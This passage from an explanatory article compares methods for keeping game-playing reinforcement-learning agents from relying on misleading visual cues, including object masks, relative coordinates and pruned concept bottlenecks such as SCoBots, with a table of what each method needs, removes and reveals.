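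A person has to choose the anchor object for each game. The player was the natural choice in most of the Atari games, but in a table-football simulation, where the agent controls eleven figures, the researchers chose the ball. The method also needs the anchor to be present and correctly located at every step. An error in the anchor's position shifts the positions of all the other objects, whereas an error in any other object's position affects only one entry on the list. Derstroff and colleagues used positions from the console's memory in the Atari games, so they didn't measure how much harm such errors would do.

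### What each method needs, removes and reveals

| Method | What people must provide | What it removes | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | A choice of visual changes that don't matter | Sensitivity to changes of that kind | Nothing |
| Masks and planes | An object detector and a list of what counts as an object | Scenery and, except with object masks, colour | What the agent can see, but not how it uses it |
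| Relative coordinates | An object detector and an anchor | Scenery and absolute position | The same |
| Unpruned concept list with a neural network | An object detector and a set of relations | Scenery | The same, with names |
| Pruned concept list with a decision tree | All of this, and someone who knows the game and reads the tree | Any object, property or relation that person deletes | The test behind each move |

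Explicit concepts aren't needed if the problem is scenery or colour. Masks handle it just as well and usually reduce performance only a little, while SCoBots scored far below the other agents in several games. But masks still require object detection, the hardest practical step, as do all the other methods in the table except augmentation. A masked agent can't see a ball that the detector has missed. Adding the masks to the original picture would give the agent another way to see the ball.

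Object detection doesn't filter out correlated objects, because a detector finds the opponent's paddle in Pong as readily as the ball. Masks and relative coordinates both seem to make agents less dependent on the opponent, but both leave it in the input, and it is unclear why they help. To remove the opponent, a person has to decide that it doesn't belong in the input.

That decision doesn't require the final agent to be a concept bottleneck. OCCAM draws its masks from a list of objects, so anyone who suspects that the opponent is misleading the agent can leave it out. With planes, this means deleting one image per frame. A team could train a SCoBot first, read its tree to find a misleading object, and then train a stronger convolutional network on masks without that object. The team would then use explicit concepts just to find the shortcut. This works only for whole objects. If the misleading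 concept is a relation between two objects that the agent needs, a mask can't hide the relation without removing one of them.
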